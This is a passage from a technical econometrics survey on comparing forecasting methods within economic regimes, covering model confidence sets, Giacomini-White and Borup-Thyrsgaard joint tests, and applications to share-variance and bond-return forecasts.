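The theorem assumes a consistent variance estimate. Bauer and Kazak get theirs from the block bootstrap, citing a 2002 consistency result by Sílvia Gonçalves and Halbert White. Under general dependence, the bootstrap is consistent only if the blocks get longer as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sample. In the earlier example where the correlation halves with each date, blocks of five give a variance 2.2 times the variance under independence, but the correct multiple is 3.0. If the blocks stay at five dates, a nominal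 5 percent test of two tied methods rejects about 9 percent of the time, however many dates the regime has.

### Losses picked out at random dates

This derivation applied the central limit theorem to the list of losses on the regime's dates. Bauer and Kazak show that the loss differential multiplied by the regime indicator is mixing in calendar time, and infer that the differentials on the regime's list are mixing too. The inference is correct for dates fixed in advance, such as scheduled policy announcements, because two dates $k$ places apart on the list are at least $k$ days apart in the calendar. It can fail when the regime's dates are random.

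Suppose every crisis lasts one day, and credit crises alternate with currency crises. At least one calm day follows each crisis, and after each calm day the next crisis begins with probability one half. This process is mixing in calendar time. Because the calm spells vary in length, knowing that today's crisis is a credit crisis barely helps predict what will happen on a given day a month from now. On the list of crisis dates, however, the two kinds alternate forever, so the type of the first crisis determines the type of the 1,001st.

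The repair is to keep every date in the sample and multiply by the indicator instead of selecting dates. Let $d_t$ be the loss differential between two methods and $\mu_l$ its mean in regime $l$, which we take as constant for simplicity. Define

$$Z_t=\mathbf 1\{S_t=l\}\,(d_t-\mu_l).$$

This variable has a value on every date, equals zero outside the regime and has mean zero. With a rolling window it depends on a finite stretch of recent data, so it is mixing, and the central limit theorem applies to the whole sample of $n$ dates:

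$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}Z_t\ \to\ N(0,V_l).$$

The regime's share of the sample, $n^l/n$, converges to its probability $p_l$. Since the average differential in the regime satisfies $\bar d^{\,l}-\mu_l=\sum_t Z_t/n^l$,

$$\sqrt{n^l}\,(\bar d^{\,l}-\mu_l)=\frac{n^{-1/2}\sum_t Z_t}{\sqrt{n^l/n}}\ \to\ N\!\left(0,\ \frac{V_l}{p_l}\right).$$

The number of dates in the regime is random, but this is not a problem because the denominator converges to a constant. Applying the same argument to all the excess losses together gives the joint normal limit that the theorem requires.

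It also covers the example of alternating crises. Suppose the expected differential is +0.3 in credit crises and −0.3 in currency crises, with independent noise on each date. The methods have equal expected loss on average over the regime, and the average differential is asymptotically normal, even though the list of crisis losses is not mixing.

### Keeping the gaps or closing them

The limiting variance can be written as

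$$\frac{V_l}{p_l}=\sum_{j=-\infty}^{\infty}\kappa(j)\,\gamma(j),$$

where $\gamma(j)$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ days apart when both days belong to the regime. The weight $\kappa(j)$ is the probability that the regime also held $j$ days earlier, given that it holds today. Datta and Du derive the same formula for the mean of a series with missing observations.

A forecaster can estimate this sum by keeping the gaps in the calendar or by closing them. Both methods give less weight to pairs of dates that are further apart. Closing the gaps never moves two dates further apart, so it gives each pair at least as much weight as keeping the gaps does.

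Suppose the regime holds every second day and the correlation between differentials halves with each day. The correct variance of the scaled mean is then 1.67 times the variance of a single differential. With weights that fall to zero at a distance of five, the estimate averages 1.49 times that variance if the gaps are closed and 1.33 if they are kept. Closing the gaps brings the estimate closer because it includes covariances between dates two, four, six and eight days apart, rather than only two and four. But it also requires estimating more covariances, which is why Datta and Du found it noisier.

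If the forecaster keeps the gaps, multiplying by the indicator also makes Datta and Du's assumption that the gaps are independent of the data unnecessary. The series $Z_t$ has no missing values, so the standard theory for correlated data applies to it directly, even after we replace $\mu_l$ by its estimate. Closing the gaps has no equally direct justification when the regimes are random. The theory therefore favours keeping the gaps, although closing them often gives a smaller bias. Both versions are easy to compute, and a method that is in the set under one but not the other is a borderline case.

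Datta and Du warn against a third estimator, which divides the estimated covariance at each distance by the number of pairs available. It estimates the variance for a series with no missing dates. In the earlier example with ten crises of ten days, its target would be 3.0, but the correct value is 2.6.

These results apply to a regime that returns many times. Rho and Vogelsang use a different limit, in which each stretch of observed or missing dates keeps its share of the sample as the sample grows. A sample with two long crises then still has only two as it grows, which may describe many financial samples better.

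### A fixed estimation window

The repair does not work if the forecaster estimates her parameters only once, because the latest loss still depends on the first observations in the sample. Bauer and Kazak allow such fixed windows, as Giacomini and White did. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample in which two methods have equal expected loss but the test statistic grows without limit.

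The algebra is in an earlier working paper, McCracken's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (2019). Outcomes are $y_t=\mu+\varepsilon_t$, with independent normal shocks of variance $\sigma^2$. Method 1 always forecasts zero. Method 2 always forecasts the average of the first $N$ outcomes, $\mu+\bar\varepsilon$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average of the first $N$ shocks. For a later outcome $y_{t+1}$, the difference in squared loss is

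$$d_t=(\mu^2-\bar\varepsilon^2)+2\varepsilon_{t+1}(\mu+\bar\varepsilon).$$

If $\mu=\sigma/\sqrt N$, the expected differential is zero. But the first term takes the same value on every date, so the covariance between two differentials does not depend on how far apart they are.

With $N=25$ and $\sigma=1$, the methods are tied when $\mu=0.2$. If the first 25 shocks average 0.1, method 2 forecasts 0.3, and its expected loss is 0.03 lower than method 1's on every later date. If they average 0.3, method 2 forecasts 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.05 higher. The estimation sample has the same effect as the coin toss in the earlier example.

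McCracken traces the error to a lemma that Halbert White and Ian Domowitz published in 1984. It states that a function of a finite number of recent values of a mixing series is itself mixing. A fixed-window loss depends on a finite number of values, but some of them lie further in the past with each new forecast, so the lemma does not cover it. Bauer and Kazak use the same lemma, so their proof has the same gap.

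The counterexample for average performance also applies to regimes. If the regimes are unrelated to the shocks, the two methods are tied in every regime, and the same estimation sample gives one method a lasting advantage in every regime. As the sample grows, each regime's confidence set drops one of the two best methods with probability tending to one, so coverage falls to zero instead of staying at 95 percent.

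How quickly this happens depends on the number of dates in the regime relative to the length of the estimation window. In McCracken's example with a window of 1,000 days, a nominal 5 percent test rejects about 6 percent of the time with 100 dates in the regime, 8 percent with 500 and 45 percent with 10,000. With a window of 25 and 1,000 dates, it rejects about 70 percent of the time. In this example, the test would over-reject only slightly for a bank with a long estimation window and a short crisis sample.

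A bank that uses a fixed window can also take the fitted forecasting rules as given and compare only those rules. The estimates are then constants, so the differentials are mixing again and the set is valid for this narrower comparison. In the example, the bank would learn whether to forecast 0.3 or zero, but not whether estimating a mean from 25 observations is a good method.

### Long memory from rolling windows

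The statistic has a normal limit under a rolling window, but neighbouring forecasts share most of their estimation data. McCracken shows that even one-day-ahead differentials are correlated across $N-1$ dates, or 999 days for a 1,000-day window. In his simulations of one-step-ahead forecasts, a nominal 5 percent test rejected between 3 and 7 percent of the time with 75 or more forecasts, and up to 9 percent with 25. The rate reached 20 percent at longer horizons in small samples.

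Shared data can also cause too few rejections. Under a rolling window with normal shocks, the correlations in McCracken's example are mostly negative, and in the limit of a long window they reduce the variance of the average to two thirds of its value under independence. Zhu and Timmermann give one half for the same case, but their derivation omits a factor of three in a fourth moment. For a window of 30 and mildly skewed shocks, the corrected calculation implies that a test that ignores the correlations rejects 3.5 percent of the time, which matches their simulation, while their published formula implies 2.0 percent.

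Strong skewness does much more harm. Zhu and Timmermann found that a nominal 5 percent Diebold-Mariano test rejected 34 percent of the time with very skewed shocks, a window of 10 and 1,000 forecasts, even after a standard correction for correlation. They recommend splitting the differentials into consecutive blocks and applying an ordinary t-test to the block means. With two blocks, this test rejected 7.9 percent of the time.

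The drawback is low power, especially with few blocks. The 5 percent critical value is 12.7 with two blocks and 2.26 with ten. Each crisis is a separate episode, though, so it can serve as a block. With ten crises, a forecaster could compare two methods using a t-test on the ten episode means, provided the episodes are far enough apart to be nearly independent. This would be a useful check on a confidence set built from short bootstrap blocks.

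### Can methods be tied at all?

Zhu and Timmermann's main objection concerns the hypothesis that two methods are equally good given everything the forecaster knows. Under squared loss, with forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the outcome $y_{t+1}$,

$$E(d_t\mid\mathcal F_t)=\bigl[f_1+f_2-2E(y_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t)\bigr](f_1-f_2).$$

Two different forecasts have the same conditional expected squared error only when the true conditional mean lies exactly halfway between them. If one method forecasts 2 percent inflation and the other 4 percent, the conditional mean must be 3 percent, and it must equal the midpoint on every other date too. Since the forecasts contain estimation errors, the conditional mean would have to move with those errors. If it also depends on data older than the estimation window, an exact tie on every date is impossible.

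In the 2020 version of their paper, Zhu and Timmermann concluded that the hypothesis can never hold with estimated parameters. In the 2022 revision, they say only that it fails in many situations, and they give some artificial exceptions. McCracken's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power* (2020) gives another exception, in which one method forecasts zero and the other forecasts the average of the last $N$ outcomes. The outcome follows an autoregression in which each of those $N$ values has a coefficient of $1/(2N)$, so its conditional mean is always half the rolling average. McCracken doubts that any economic series behaves like this.

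He also points out a contradiction with three forecasters. If the conditional mean of inflation is always halfway between the forecasts of Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, and also halfway between those of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, then J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs must always make the same forecast. Three methods with different forecasts could therefore never be tied under this kind of equality, so a confidence set based on it would have little use for its ability to handle ties.

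Regime-wise equality is much easier to satisfy because it requires the expression above to be zero only on average within each regime. Suppose that in a crisis one method always forecasts 1 above the conditional mean, another always forecasts 1 below it, and a third forecasts the conditional mean plus independent noise with mean zero and variance 1. Each has an expected squared loss 1 above the minimum, so all three are tied in that regime, even though the third is better than the others whenever its noise is small.

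Zhu and Timmermann say that their objection does not apply to the hypothesis that a loss differential has an unconditional mean of zero. With $K$ regimes, regime-wise equality consists of $K$ such hypotheses, one for the product of the differential and each regime indicator. The objection therefore does not apply to coarse regimes under either a rolling or a fixed window, although fixed windows still have McCracken's problem. The objection becomes more relevant with finer regimes, because each new regime adds another equation that tied methods must satisfy.

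Exact ties may still be rare in practice, but the coverage guarantee also holds when a regime has a single best method.

The distinction affects the standard errors. If two methods are equally good given all information, their one-step-ahead loss differentials are serially uncorrelated, so the simple variance is enough. Equality within each regime does not imply that the differentials are uncorrelated, so a forecaster who builds regime-wise sets has to allow for correlation even when forecasting only one day ahead.

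### Covering every regime at once

The theorem guarantees coverage separately for each regime. Bauer and Kazak control the family-wise error rate within a regime, but the chance that at least one of several sets misses a best method can be much higher. If there are $K$ regimes and each set fails with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\text{every set contains all its best methods})\ge 1-K\alpha.$$

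With five regimes and $\alpha=5$ percent, the guaranteed joint coverage is only 75 percent. If the sets were independent, it would be $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent.

The sets for different regimes can be dependent even though the regimes never share a date. Losses on the last calm days before a crisis may be correlated with losses on the first crisis days, and rolling windows share estimation data across the boundary. If the vectors of loss differentials are uncorrelated across dates and the methods are tied, the whole-sample central limit theorem implies that the averages for different regimes are asymptotically independent.

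To guarantee 95 percent joint coverage, the forecaster can build each set at level $5/K$ percent. This makes it harder to exclude the worse method, and the table shows by how much when there are two methods. The last column assumes a difference that an ordinary 5 percent test would detect 80 percent of the time.

| Regimes | Guaranteed joint coverage at 5% each | Joint coverage if independent | Corrected level per regime | Critical value | Chance of detection after correction |
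|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 5% | 1.96 | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 2.5% | 2.24 | 71% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 1% | 2.58 | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 0.5% | 2.81 | 50% |

With five regimes, the forecaster would need about 49 percent more dates in a regime to restore the chance of detection there to 80 percent. The correction raises the critical value by a smaller percentage when there are many methods, because the value is already high. For 20 methods with nearly independent losses, correcting for five regimes raises it from about 2.8 to 3.3.

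The correction is necessary only when a user relies on several sets at once. A risk manager who looks up only the set for today's regime can rely on that set's 95 percent coverage. She needs joint coverage if she combines the sets, for example to argue that one method is among the best in every regime or that no method is, or if she tells a regulator that all the sets are correct.

She can divide the 5 percent error unequally among the regimes, and the guarantee still holds as long as she chooses the levels before seeing the losses. With one crisis regime and four regimes that have plenty of data, she could use 3 percent for the crisis set and 0.5 percent for each of the others. For two methods, the critical value in the crisis regime would then be 2.17 instead of 2.58. In the other regimes it would rise to 2.81, but the increase matters less there because larger samples give smaller standard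 errors.

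## Testing all regimes jointly and then ranking the methods

The main alternative to building a separate set for each regime is to test all the regimes at once and then use a rule to choose methods for today's regime. Giacomini and White proposed this approach for two methods, and *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods* (Borup and Thyrsgaard, 2017) extended it to many. Joint testing can detect differences that separate tests miss, but it can also drop a method in a regime where there is little evidence against that method.

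### One test for all the means

Two methods are equally good in every regime exactly when the loss differential $d_t$, multiplied by each regime's indicator, has mean zero. Giacomini and White test all these means together. Their test also allows conditioning variables other than regimes. The forecaster chooses $q$ variables that she knows on the forecast date, collects them in a vector $h_t$ called the test function, and computes $z_t=h_t d_t$. If the methods are equally good given all information, every element of $z_t$ has mean zero. The test statistic for forecasts one step ahead is

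$$W=n\,\bar z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar z,\qquad \hat\Omega=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}z_t z_t'.$$

This Wald statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom in large samples under the null hypothesis, so with two test functions the 5 percent critical value is 5.99. A forecaster can compute the statistic by regressing a constant 1 on the elements of $z_t$ and multiplying the uncentred $R^2$ by $n$.

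The uncentred matrix $\hat\Omega$ averages the products of the elements of $z_t$ without subtracting their means, which are zero under the null. It omits covariances between dates, which are zero for one-step forecasts if the methods are equally good given all information. For forecasts $k$ steps ahead, Giacomini and White add the covariances between dates up to $k-1$ apart. Testing only for equality within each regime requires more lags.

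### A sum of squared t-statistics

With one indicator per regime, the joint statistic has a simple relation to separate tests. Only one indicator is nonzero on any date, so the product of two different elements of $z_t$ is always zero and $\hat\Omega$ is diagonal. Let regime $l$ have $n_l$ dates, a mean differential $\bar d_l$ and a variance $s_l^2$ around that mean. The $l$-th element of $\bar z$ is $n_l\bar d_l/n$, and the $l$-th diagonal element of $\hat\Omega$ is $n_l(s_l^2+\bar d_l^2)/n$. Substituting these gives

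$$W=\sum_{l=1}^{K}\frac{n_l\,\bar d_l^{\,2}}{s_l^2+\bar d_l^{\,2}}.$$

Each term is a squared t-statistic for one regime, except that the denominator includes $\bar d_l^2$ as well as the variance. Bauer and Kazak study the version with a constant and an indicator for one of two regimes, which gives the same value of $W$.

The joint test compares the sum with 5.99 when there are two regimes, while separate 5 percent tests compare each term with $1.96^2=3.84$. They can disagree in either direction:

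| Regime 1 | Regime 2 | Sum | Separate tests | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.2 | 4.7 | Reject in regime 1 | Does not reject |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | Reject in neither | Rejects |

In the first case, the second regime adds almost nothing to the sum but raises the critical value. In the second case, two moderately large differences are jointly significant, although neither is significant on its own.

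The first case makes the separate tests look better than they are, because the cut-off of 3.84 is not corrected for testing two regimes. The corrected cut-off is 5.02, and 4.5 is below that too.

Suppose the methods differ in only one regime, and the forecaster wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With two regimes, the joint test needs about 23 percent more dates in that regime than an ordinary 5 percent test there. With five regimes, it needs about 63 percent more. Separate tests with the correction need 21 and 49 percent more. If there are two regimes and the evidence is equally strong in both, the joint test needs about 39 percent fewer dates in each than the ordinary test.

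The choice of test functions affects the test's power. Giacomini and White warn that the test may have no power if the forecaster leaves out a variable that predicts the loss differential, and that it loses power if she adds variables that don't.

### The inflated denominator

Bauer and Kazak give a second reason why the joint test can miss a difference in a single regime. Their Lemma 3.1 assumes two regimes, with regime 1 occurring on a share $p$ of dates. The expected differentials are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and the differential has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both regimes. The lemma uses the true, centred covariance matrix of $z_t$, unlike Giacomini and White's one-step statistic. Regime 1's own contribution to the joint statistic is then

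$$\frac{n_1\bar d_1^{\,2}}{\sigma^2}\times\frac{\sigma^2+p\Delta_2^2}{\sigma^2+(1-p)\Delta_1^2+p\Delta_2^2}.$$

The first factor is the squared t-statistic from a separate test, and the second is less than one whenever $\Delta_1$ is not zero. This is because the differential times the indicator is zero outside regime 1 and averages $\Delta_1$ inside it, so part of the product's variance comes from changes of regime, which the joint test counts as noise.

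Suppose crises make up 40 of 200 dates, the differential has a variance of 1, and the methods differ by 0.4 in crises and not at all in calm times. If the crisis sample mean equals its expected value, the squared t-statistic for crises is $40\times0.16=6.4$, which exceeds both 3.84 and 5.99. But the second factor is $1/(1+0.8\times0.16)=0.887$, so crises contribute only 5.7 to the joint statistic, less than the 5.99 needed to reject. Whether the joint test rejects then depends on the calm dates, where the methods are equally good.

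Of the other two terms in the formula, only the cross term disappears when the methods are tied in regime 2, although Bauer and Kazak state that both do. Regime 2 still contributes $n_2\bar d_2^2/\sigma^2$, which averages one in that case, so chance differences there can push the joint statistic over its critical value.

The inflation is usually modest. In Bauer and Kazak's simulations, $\sigma^2$ is 2 and $\Delta_1$ is at most 0.6 in absolute value, so with equally likely regimes and a tie in regime 2, the denominator grows by at most 9 percent. The increase in the critical value from 3.84 to 5.99 matters much more. A forecaster could avoid the inflation by measuring the variance around each regime's mean, which makes the joint statistic an exact sum of ordinary squared t-statistics.

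### More than two methods

Borup and Thyrsgaard list the $m$ methods and take the $m-1$ loss differentials between neighbours. They multiply each differential by each of the $q$ test functions and test whether all the products have mean zero. Under that null hypothesis, the test statistic converges to a chi-squared distribution with $q(m-1)$ degrees of freedom. For 20 methods and two regimes, there are 38 degrees of freedom and the 5 percent critical value is 53.4.

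The order of the list does not affect the result. If it is A, B, C, the differentials are A minus B and B minus C. Reordering it as B, C, A gives B minus C and C minus A, and the second of these is minus the sum of the original two. Any reordering amounts to multiplying the vector of differentials by an invertible matrix. If $M$ is the corresponding matrix for the products, the mean becomes $M\bar z$ and the covariance matrix $M\hat\Omega M'$, so

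$$(M\bar z)'(M\hat\Omega M')^{-1}(M\bar z)=\bar z'\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar z.$$

One test is therefore enough, and removing a method from the middle of the list causes no ambiguity.

A larger problem is the size of the covariance matrix, which has 741 distinct entries for 38 products. With one indicator per regime, the entries that link different regimes are zero. That leaves 380, but the forecaster has to estimate half of these from the crisis dates alone. If there are fewer than 19 crisis dates, the matrix has no inverse and the forecaster cannot compute the statistic. The maximum t-statistic avoids this problem because it uses only the variance of each method's excess loss.

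Borup and Thyrsgaard offer two corrections. The first, thresholding, sets small off-diagonal entries of the matrix to zero, because estimates of true covariances near zero add mostly noise. This reduces false rejections when there are many products. However, which entries are small can depend on the order of the list, so the order can matter unless the sample is large.

The second correction increases power when only a few of the many means differ from zero. It adds a term to the statistic if any single mean is more than

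$$\log(\log n)\,\sqrt{\log\bigl(q(m-1)\bigr)}$$

standard errors from zero. The term is the sum of the squared t-ratios of all such means, multiplied by $\sqrt{q(m-1)}$. With 500 dates and 38 products, the threshold is 3.5 standard errors. A mean that passes it adds at least 75 to the statistic, which is enough for a rejection on its own.

The threshold is too low when there are few products. For two methods, two test functions and 250 dates, it is 1.42 standard errors, and at least one of two independent means will exceed that by chance about 29 percent of the time. In Borup and Thyrsgaard's simulations of this case, a nominal 10 percent test also rejected a true null 29 percent of the time. Borup and Thyrsgaard expect forecasters to use the correction mainly when there are many methods.

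### From a rejection to a ranking

A rejection shows that the methods differ somewhere, but not which method is worse or in which regime. For two methods, Giacomini and White regress the loss differential on the test functions, use their current values to predict the next differential, and choose the method with the lower predicted loss. They let the user set a threshold for switching, which could reflect the cost of changing methods.

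Borup and Thyrsgaard turn this into an elimination procedure modelled on the model confidence set:

1. Over a recent window of dates, regress the loss differentials on the test functions. Use today's values to predict the differentials, and rank the methods by predicted loss.
2. Apply the joint test to all the methods that remain.
3. If it rejects, drop the method with the highest predicted loss and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

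When the test functions are regime indicators, the regression gives the mean differential over past dates that were in today's regime. The ranking therefore depends only on those dates, while the test uses dates from every regime.

The earlier example with methods A, B and C, 400 calm dates and 100 crisis dates shows the difference this makes. With the true variances, the joint test gives the following results.

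| Today's regime | Methods left | Calm part | Crisis part | Total | Critical value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | A, B, C | 8.7 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 9.49 | Drop C |
| Calm | A, B | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 5.99 | Drop B, leaving {A} |
| Crisis | A, B, C | 8.7 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 9.49 | Drop A |
| Crisis | B, C | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.99 | Stop with {B, C} |

The crisis set is the same as under separate testing. The calm set shrinks from {A, B} to {A} because the joint test rejected equality between A and B based on their crisis losses.

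After finding the best set, the forecaster can repeat the procedure on the dropped methods to find a second-best set, and continue until every method is ranked. In the example, the ranked sets on calm dates are {A} and then {B, C}. B is grouped with C even though its calm loss is closer to A's, at 0.05 above A's and 0.15 below C's.

Borup and Thyrsgaard call these "method confidence sets", but their theorems concern the test and do not give the sets a coverage probability.

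The forecaster can also use the best set to make a forecast. If the set contains one method, she uses that method. Otherwise, she averages the forecasts of all the methods in it, with either equal weights or weights estimated from past performance.

### Dropping a method for its losses in another regime

Bauer and Kazak's main objection is that a large difference in one regime can trigger eliminations in another, where the evidence is weak. For example, B is eliminated on calm dates even though its disadvantage there is only 0.71 standard errors. Once the joint test has rejected, the rule eliminates the method with the higher mean loss in today's regime, however small or noisy the difference.

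The problem remains in large samples. Suppose A and B are exactly tied for best in calm times but differ in crises. As the sample grows, the probability that the joint test rejects tends to one, and the rule then drops whichever method has the higher mean loss on calm dates. The probability that the calm set contains both methods therefore falls to zero.

The level condition, one of the model confidence set's three conditions, fails within a given regime because the joint test can reject due to the other regimes.

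The rule can also drop the better method. Suppose B is truly better than A by 0.05 on calm dates, and the crisis difference is so large that the joint test always rejects. With 400 calm dates, the standard error of the difference is 0.07, so the rule drops B about 24 percent of the time because B has the higher average loss in the sample. A separate 5 percent test would drop B only 0.4 percent of the time. In Bauer and Kazak's simulations, the joint procedure dropped the better method in up to 40 percent of samples.

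After a rejection, Giacomini and White suggest further tests to find which elements of the test function caused it. They propose controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. Bauer and Kazak suggest closed testing instead, which is simple with two methods and two regimes. The forecaster declares a difference in a regime only if both the joint test and that regime's own 5 percent test reject. For A and B, the joint statistic of 13.0 and the crisis part of 12.5 are significant, but the calm part of 0.5 is not, so she would drop A in crises and keep both methods in calm times. If the two parts were 3.5 each, the joint test would reject but neither regime's own test would, so she would conclude that the methods differ without knowing in which regime.

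### What the joint approach is good for

The objection matters most to someone who wants every best method in the set, such as a regulator who has to justify excluding a bank's model. A forecaster who needs only one good forecast may care less. If two methods are tied in a regime, they have the same expected loss, so she can use either one alone, though she gives up any gain from averaging them.

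Even if the methods are not quite tied, choosing the one with the lower sample mean loss adds little loss on average, because a wrong choice is likely only when the true difference is small. If the estimated difference is normally distributed around the true one, the average loss from this rule exceeds that of the better method by at most 0.17 standard errors of the difference. For A and B on calm dates, that is about 0.012, compared with losses of about 1. In large samples the rule also keeps at least one of the best methods in today's regime, because it ranks such a method first.

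Another advantage is that the test functions need not be regime indicators. With a constant and a continuous variable $x_t$, the regression is

$$d_t=\varphi_0+\varphi_1x_t+u_t,$$

and the joint hypothesis is $\varphi_0=\varphi_1=0$. The forecaster does not have to choose where calm ends and crisis begins, and she can use all her observations to estimate how relative performance changes with $x_t$. In return she assumes a linear relationship. If one method is better at both high and low values of $x_t$ and worse in between, the test may find nothing.

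The test rejects even when one method is better by the same amount at all values of $x_t$, so a rejection alone does not show that relative performance depends on $x_t$. Evidence of dependence has to come from $\varphi_1$, or from forecasts that improve when the forecaster uses $x_t$ to choose between methods.

### Forecasting the variance of share returns

Borup and Thyrsgaard applied their procedure to forecasts of the next day's variance of the S&P 500, a US share index. They measured each day's variance by summing squared five-minute returns on a fund that tracks the index. Their data covered 3,232 days from February 2001 to December 2013. They compared 13 methods, including a random walk, several GARCH models and heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) models, which predict variance from its averages over the past day, week and month. They estimated each method on a rolling window of 1,000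 days and used another 1,000 days of losses for the first ranking, which left 1,210 days to study the sets.

The loss function was QLIKE, $x-\log x-1$, where $x$ is the measured variance divided by the forecast. It penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A forecast of half the measured variance has a loss of 0.31, and one of twice the measured variance has a loss of 0.19.

Two methods had almost the same average loss. One was HARQ, a HAR model that allows for measurement error in the daily variance, with 0.1518, and the other was realized GARCH, which adds the measured variance to a GARCH model, with 0.1522. A test of equal average performance gave a p-value of 0.99. But the best set contained them on different days:

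| Method | In the best set after a negative return | In the best set after other days |
|---|---|---|
| HARQ | 61% | 24% |
| Realized GARCH | 36% | 73% |

Four other HAR models, which distinguish between upward and downward price movements, were also practically tied on average (p-value 0.39). Three of them were in the best set on 61 to 70 percent of days after a negative return and on 3 to 7 percent of other days. The fourth was in the best set on 12 percent of days after a negative return and on 59 percent of other days.

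These frequencies do not measure how strong the evidence was in each state. The procedure used the joint test at the 10 percent level, so a difference that appeared only after negative returns could also have removed methods on other days. The sets also changed over time. The basic HAR model was regularly in the best set after non-negative returns until the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within the day. After that, it dropped out. A ranking that changes like this violates Bauer and Kazak's assumption that the ranking is stable within each regime.

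For the combined forecast, Borup and Thyrsgaard added price jumps and past loss differentials to the test functions. They used weights between equal weights and least-squares weights estimated on the previous 375 days. The combined forecast's loss was 17 to 18 percent lower than the basic HAR model's and 4 to 5 percent lower than those of HARQ and realized GARCH. The improvement over HARQ had p-values between 0.003 and 0.030, depending on the weights.

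Combining all 13 methods without first selecting a set did about 18 percent worse than the conditional combination. Some of that gap probably comes from estimating 13 weights instead of a few. The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from knowing the state of the market, because it includes no combination that selected methods by their average performance.

### Forecasting bond returns

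*Predicting Bond Return Predictability* (Borup, Eriksen and colleagues, 2024) later included that comparison in a study of monthly returns on US Treasury bonds in excess of the return on a one-month bill. The figures here come from a 2020 manuscript of the same title, so the published ones may differ. The benchmark was the expectations hypothesis, which here means that the expected excess return is constant and no variable helps to predict it. Five rival methods each used a standard predictor or group of predictors based on interest rates or the wider economy.

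The data covered bonds with maturities of two to five years from 1962 to 2018. The first ranking used losses from the forecasts for 1990 to 1999, and the evaluation used the forecasts for 2000 to 2018. The test functions were a constant and one state variable, either a survey index of purchasing managers, which tracks economic activity, or an index of macroeconomic uncertainty. With six methods and two test functions, the joint test had ten degrees of freedom.

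No single predictor reliably beat the benchmark on average, and the joint test with only a constant did not reject equal performance for any maturity. With either state variable, the test strongly rejected equal performance for every maturity. The procedure tended to eliminate the benchmark when activity was high or uncertainty was low, which suggests that bond returns were more predictable at those times.

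To evaluate the combinations, the manuscript uses the percentage by which a forecast's mean squared error is lower than the benchmark's:

| Forecast | Reduction in mean squared error, across maturities |
|---|---|
| Average of all methods | 4.58% to 6.08% |
| Average of the best set, by economic activity | 5.11% to 7.98% |
| Average of the best set, by uncertainty | 4.98% to 9.86% |

Most improvements over the plain average were statistically significant. Selecting methods by their past average performance did not significantly improve on the plain average, so the gain appears to come from the state variables and not just from using fewer methods. The improvement was concentrated in periods of low activity or high uncertainty, when most individual predictors did worse than the benchmark.

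Separate sets would have been hard to build with these data. Each ranking used the latest 120 months, and the manuscript defines low activity as the lowest 20 percent of index values, so a set for low-activity months alone would have used about 24 observations on average. The regression used all 120. But the evaluation period contained only two recessions, so there is little evidence on how well the combination would do in other recessions.

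## Methods that are best in every state, and sets that are updated over time

To build a model confidence set for each regime, a forecaster has to divide economic conditions into regimes and decide in advance when to evaluate the methods. Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2022), in *Conditional superior predictive ability*, avoid defining regimes by looking for a method that is best at every value of a continuous state variable. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, construct sets that the forecaster can update after every new loss, so the evaluation date doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

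### Testing the worst point of a curve

Li and colleagues start with one benchmark method and several rivals. Let $X_t$ be a state variable, such as market volatility, and let

$$h_j(x)=E(L_{j,t}-L_{0,t}\mid X_t=x)$$

be rival $j$'s expected loss minus the benchmark's when the state is $x$. The benchmark has conditional superior predictive ability if $h_j(x)\ge 0$ for every rival and every $x$. This extends the hypothesis that one method is at least as good as another in every regime to a continuous state and many rivals.

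Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2020), a draft with the same title, describes the test:

1. For each rival, regress the loss differential on polynomials in $X_t$. The fitted curve $\hat h_j(x)$ estimates $h_j(x)$.
2. Compute the curve's standard error $\hat s_j(x)$ at each $x$, allowing for correlation over time.
3. Simulate many sets of random curves with the same covariance as the estimation errors, and divide each curve by its standard error. Record the highest point of each set, over all rivals and states, and let $k$ be the 95th percentile of these values.
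4. Add $k$ standard errors to each fitted curve and find the lowest point:
$$\hat\eta=\min_j\min_x\bigl[\hat h_j(x)+k\,\hat s_j(x)\bigr].$$
Reject the benchmark if $\hat\eta$ is negative.

For a single state chosen in advance, $k$ would be 1.645. It is larger here because the lowest of many estimated points is often low by chance. To avoid making $k$ larger than necessary, Li and colleagues first discard the rivals and states where the benchmark is clearly ahead, since the lowest point cannot plausibly lie there.

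The number of polynomial terms has to grow with the sample size, because otherwise the fitted curve could not match a complicated true curve. The usual central limit theorem covers only a fixed number of coefficients, so Li and colleagues prove a normal approximation for the maximum that also holds for dependent data.

In the simulations, $X_t$ is standard normal and each rival's curve is $1-a\,e^{-(x-c)^2}$. With $a=1$, the benchmark ties each rival at $x=c$ and is better everywhere else. The nominal 5 percent test was conservative in this case, rejecting between 0.3 and 4.8 percent of the time. A simpler standard error raised the rejection rate to 8.4 percent in the worst case, with 250 observations and strongly correlated errors.

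With $a=1.5$ and $c=0$, the benchmark is worse by 0.5 at the centre but better by up to 1 far from it. It is worse on about 48 percent of dates, but its expected loss is lower by 0.13 on average, so a test of average superiority should not reject it. With three rivals, the conditional test rejected the benchmark in 98 percent of samples when errors were uncorrelated, 89 percent when their autocorrelation was 0.4 and 47 percent when it was 0.8. With five rivals, the rejection rate at an autocorrelation of 0.8 rose to 56 percent. All the rivals have the same curve in this design, so each one adds evidence. If only one were better than the benchmark, adding others would raise $k$ and could reduce power.

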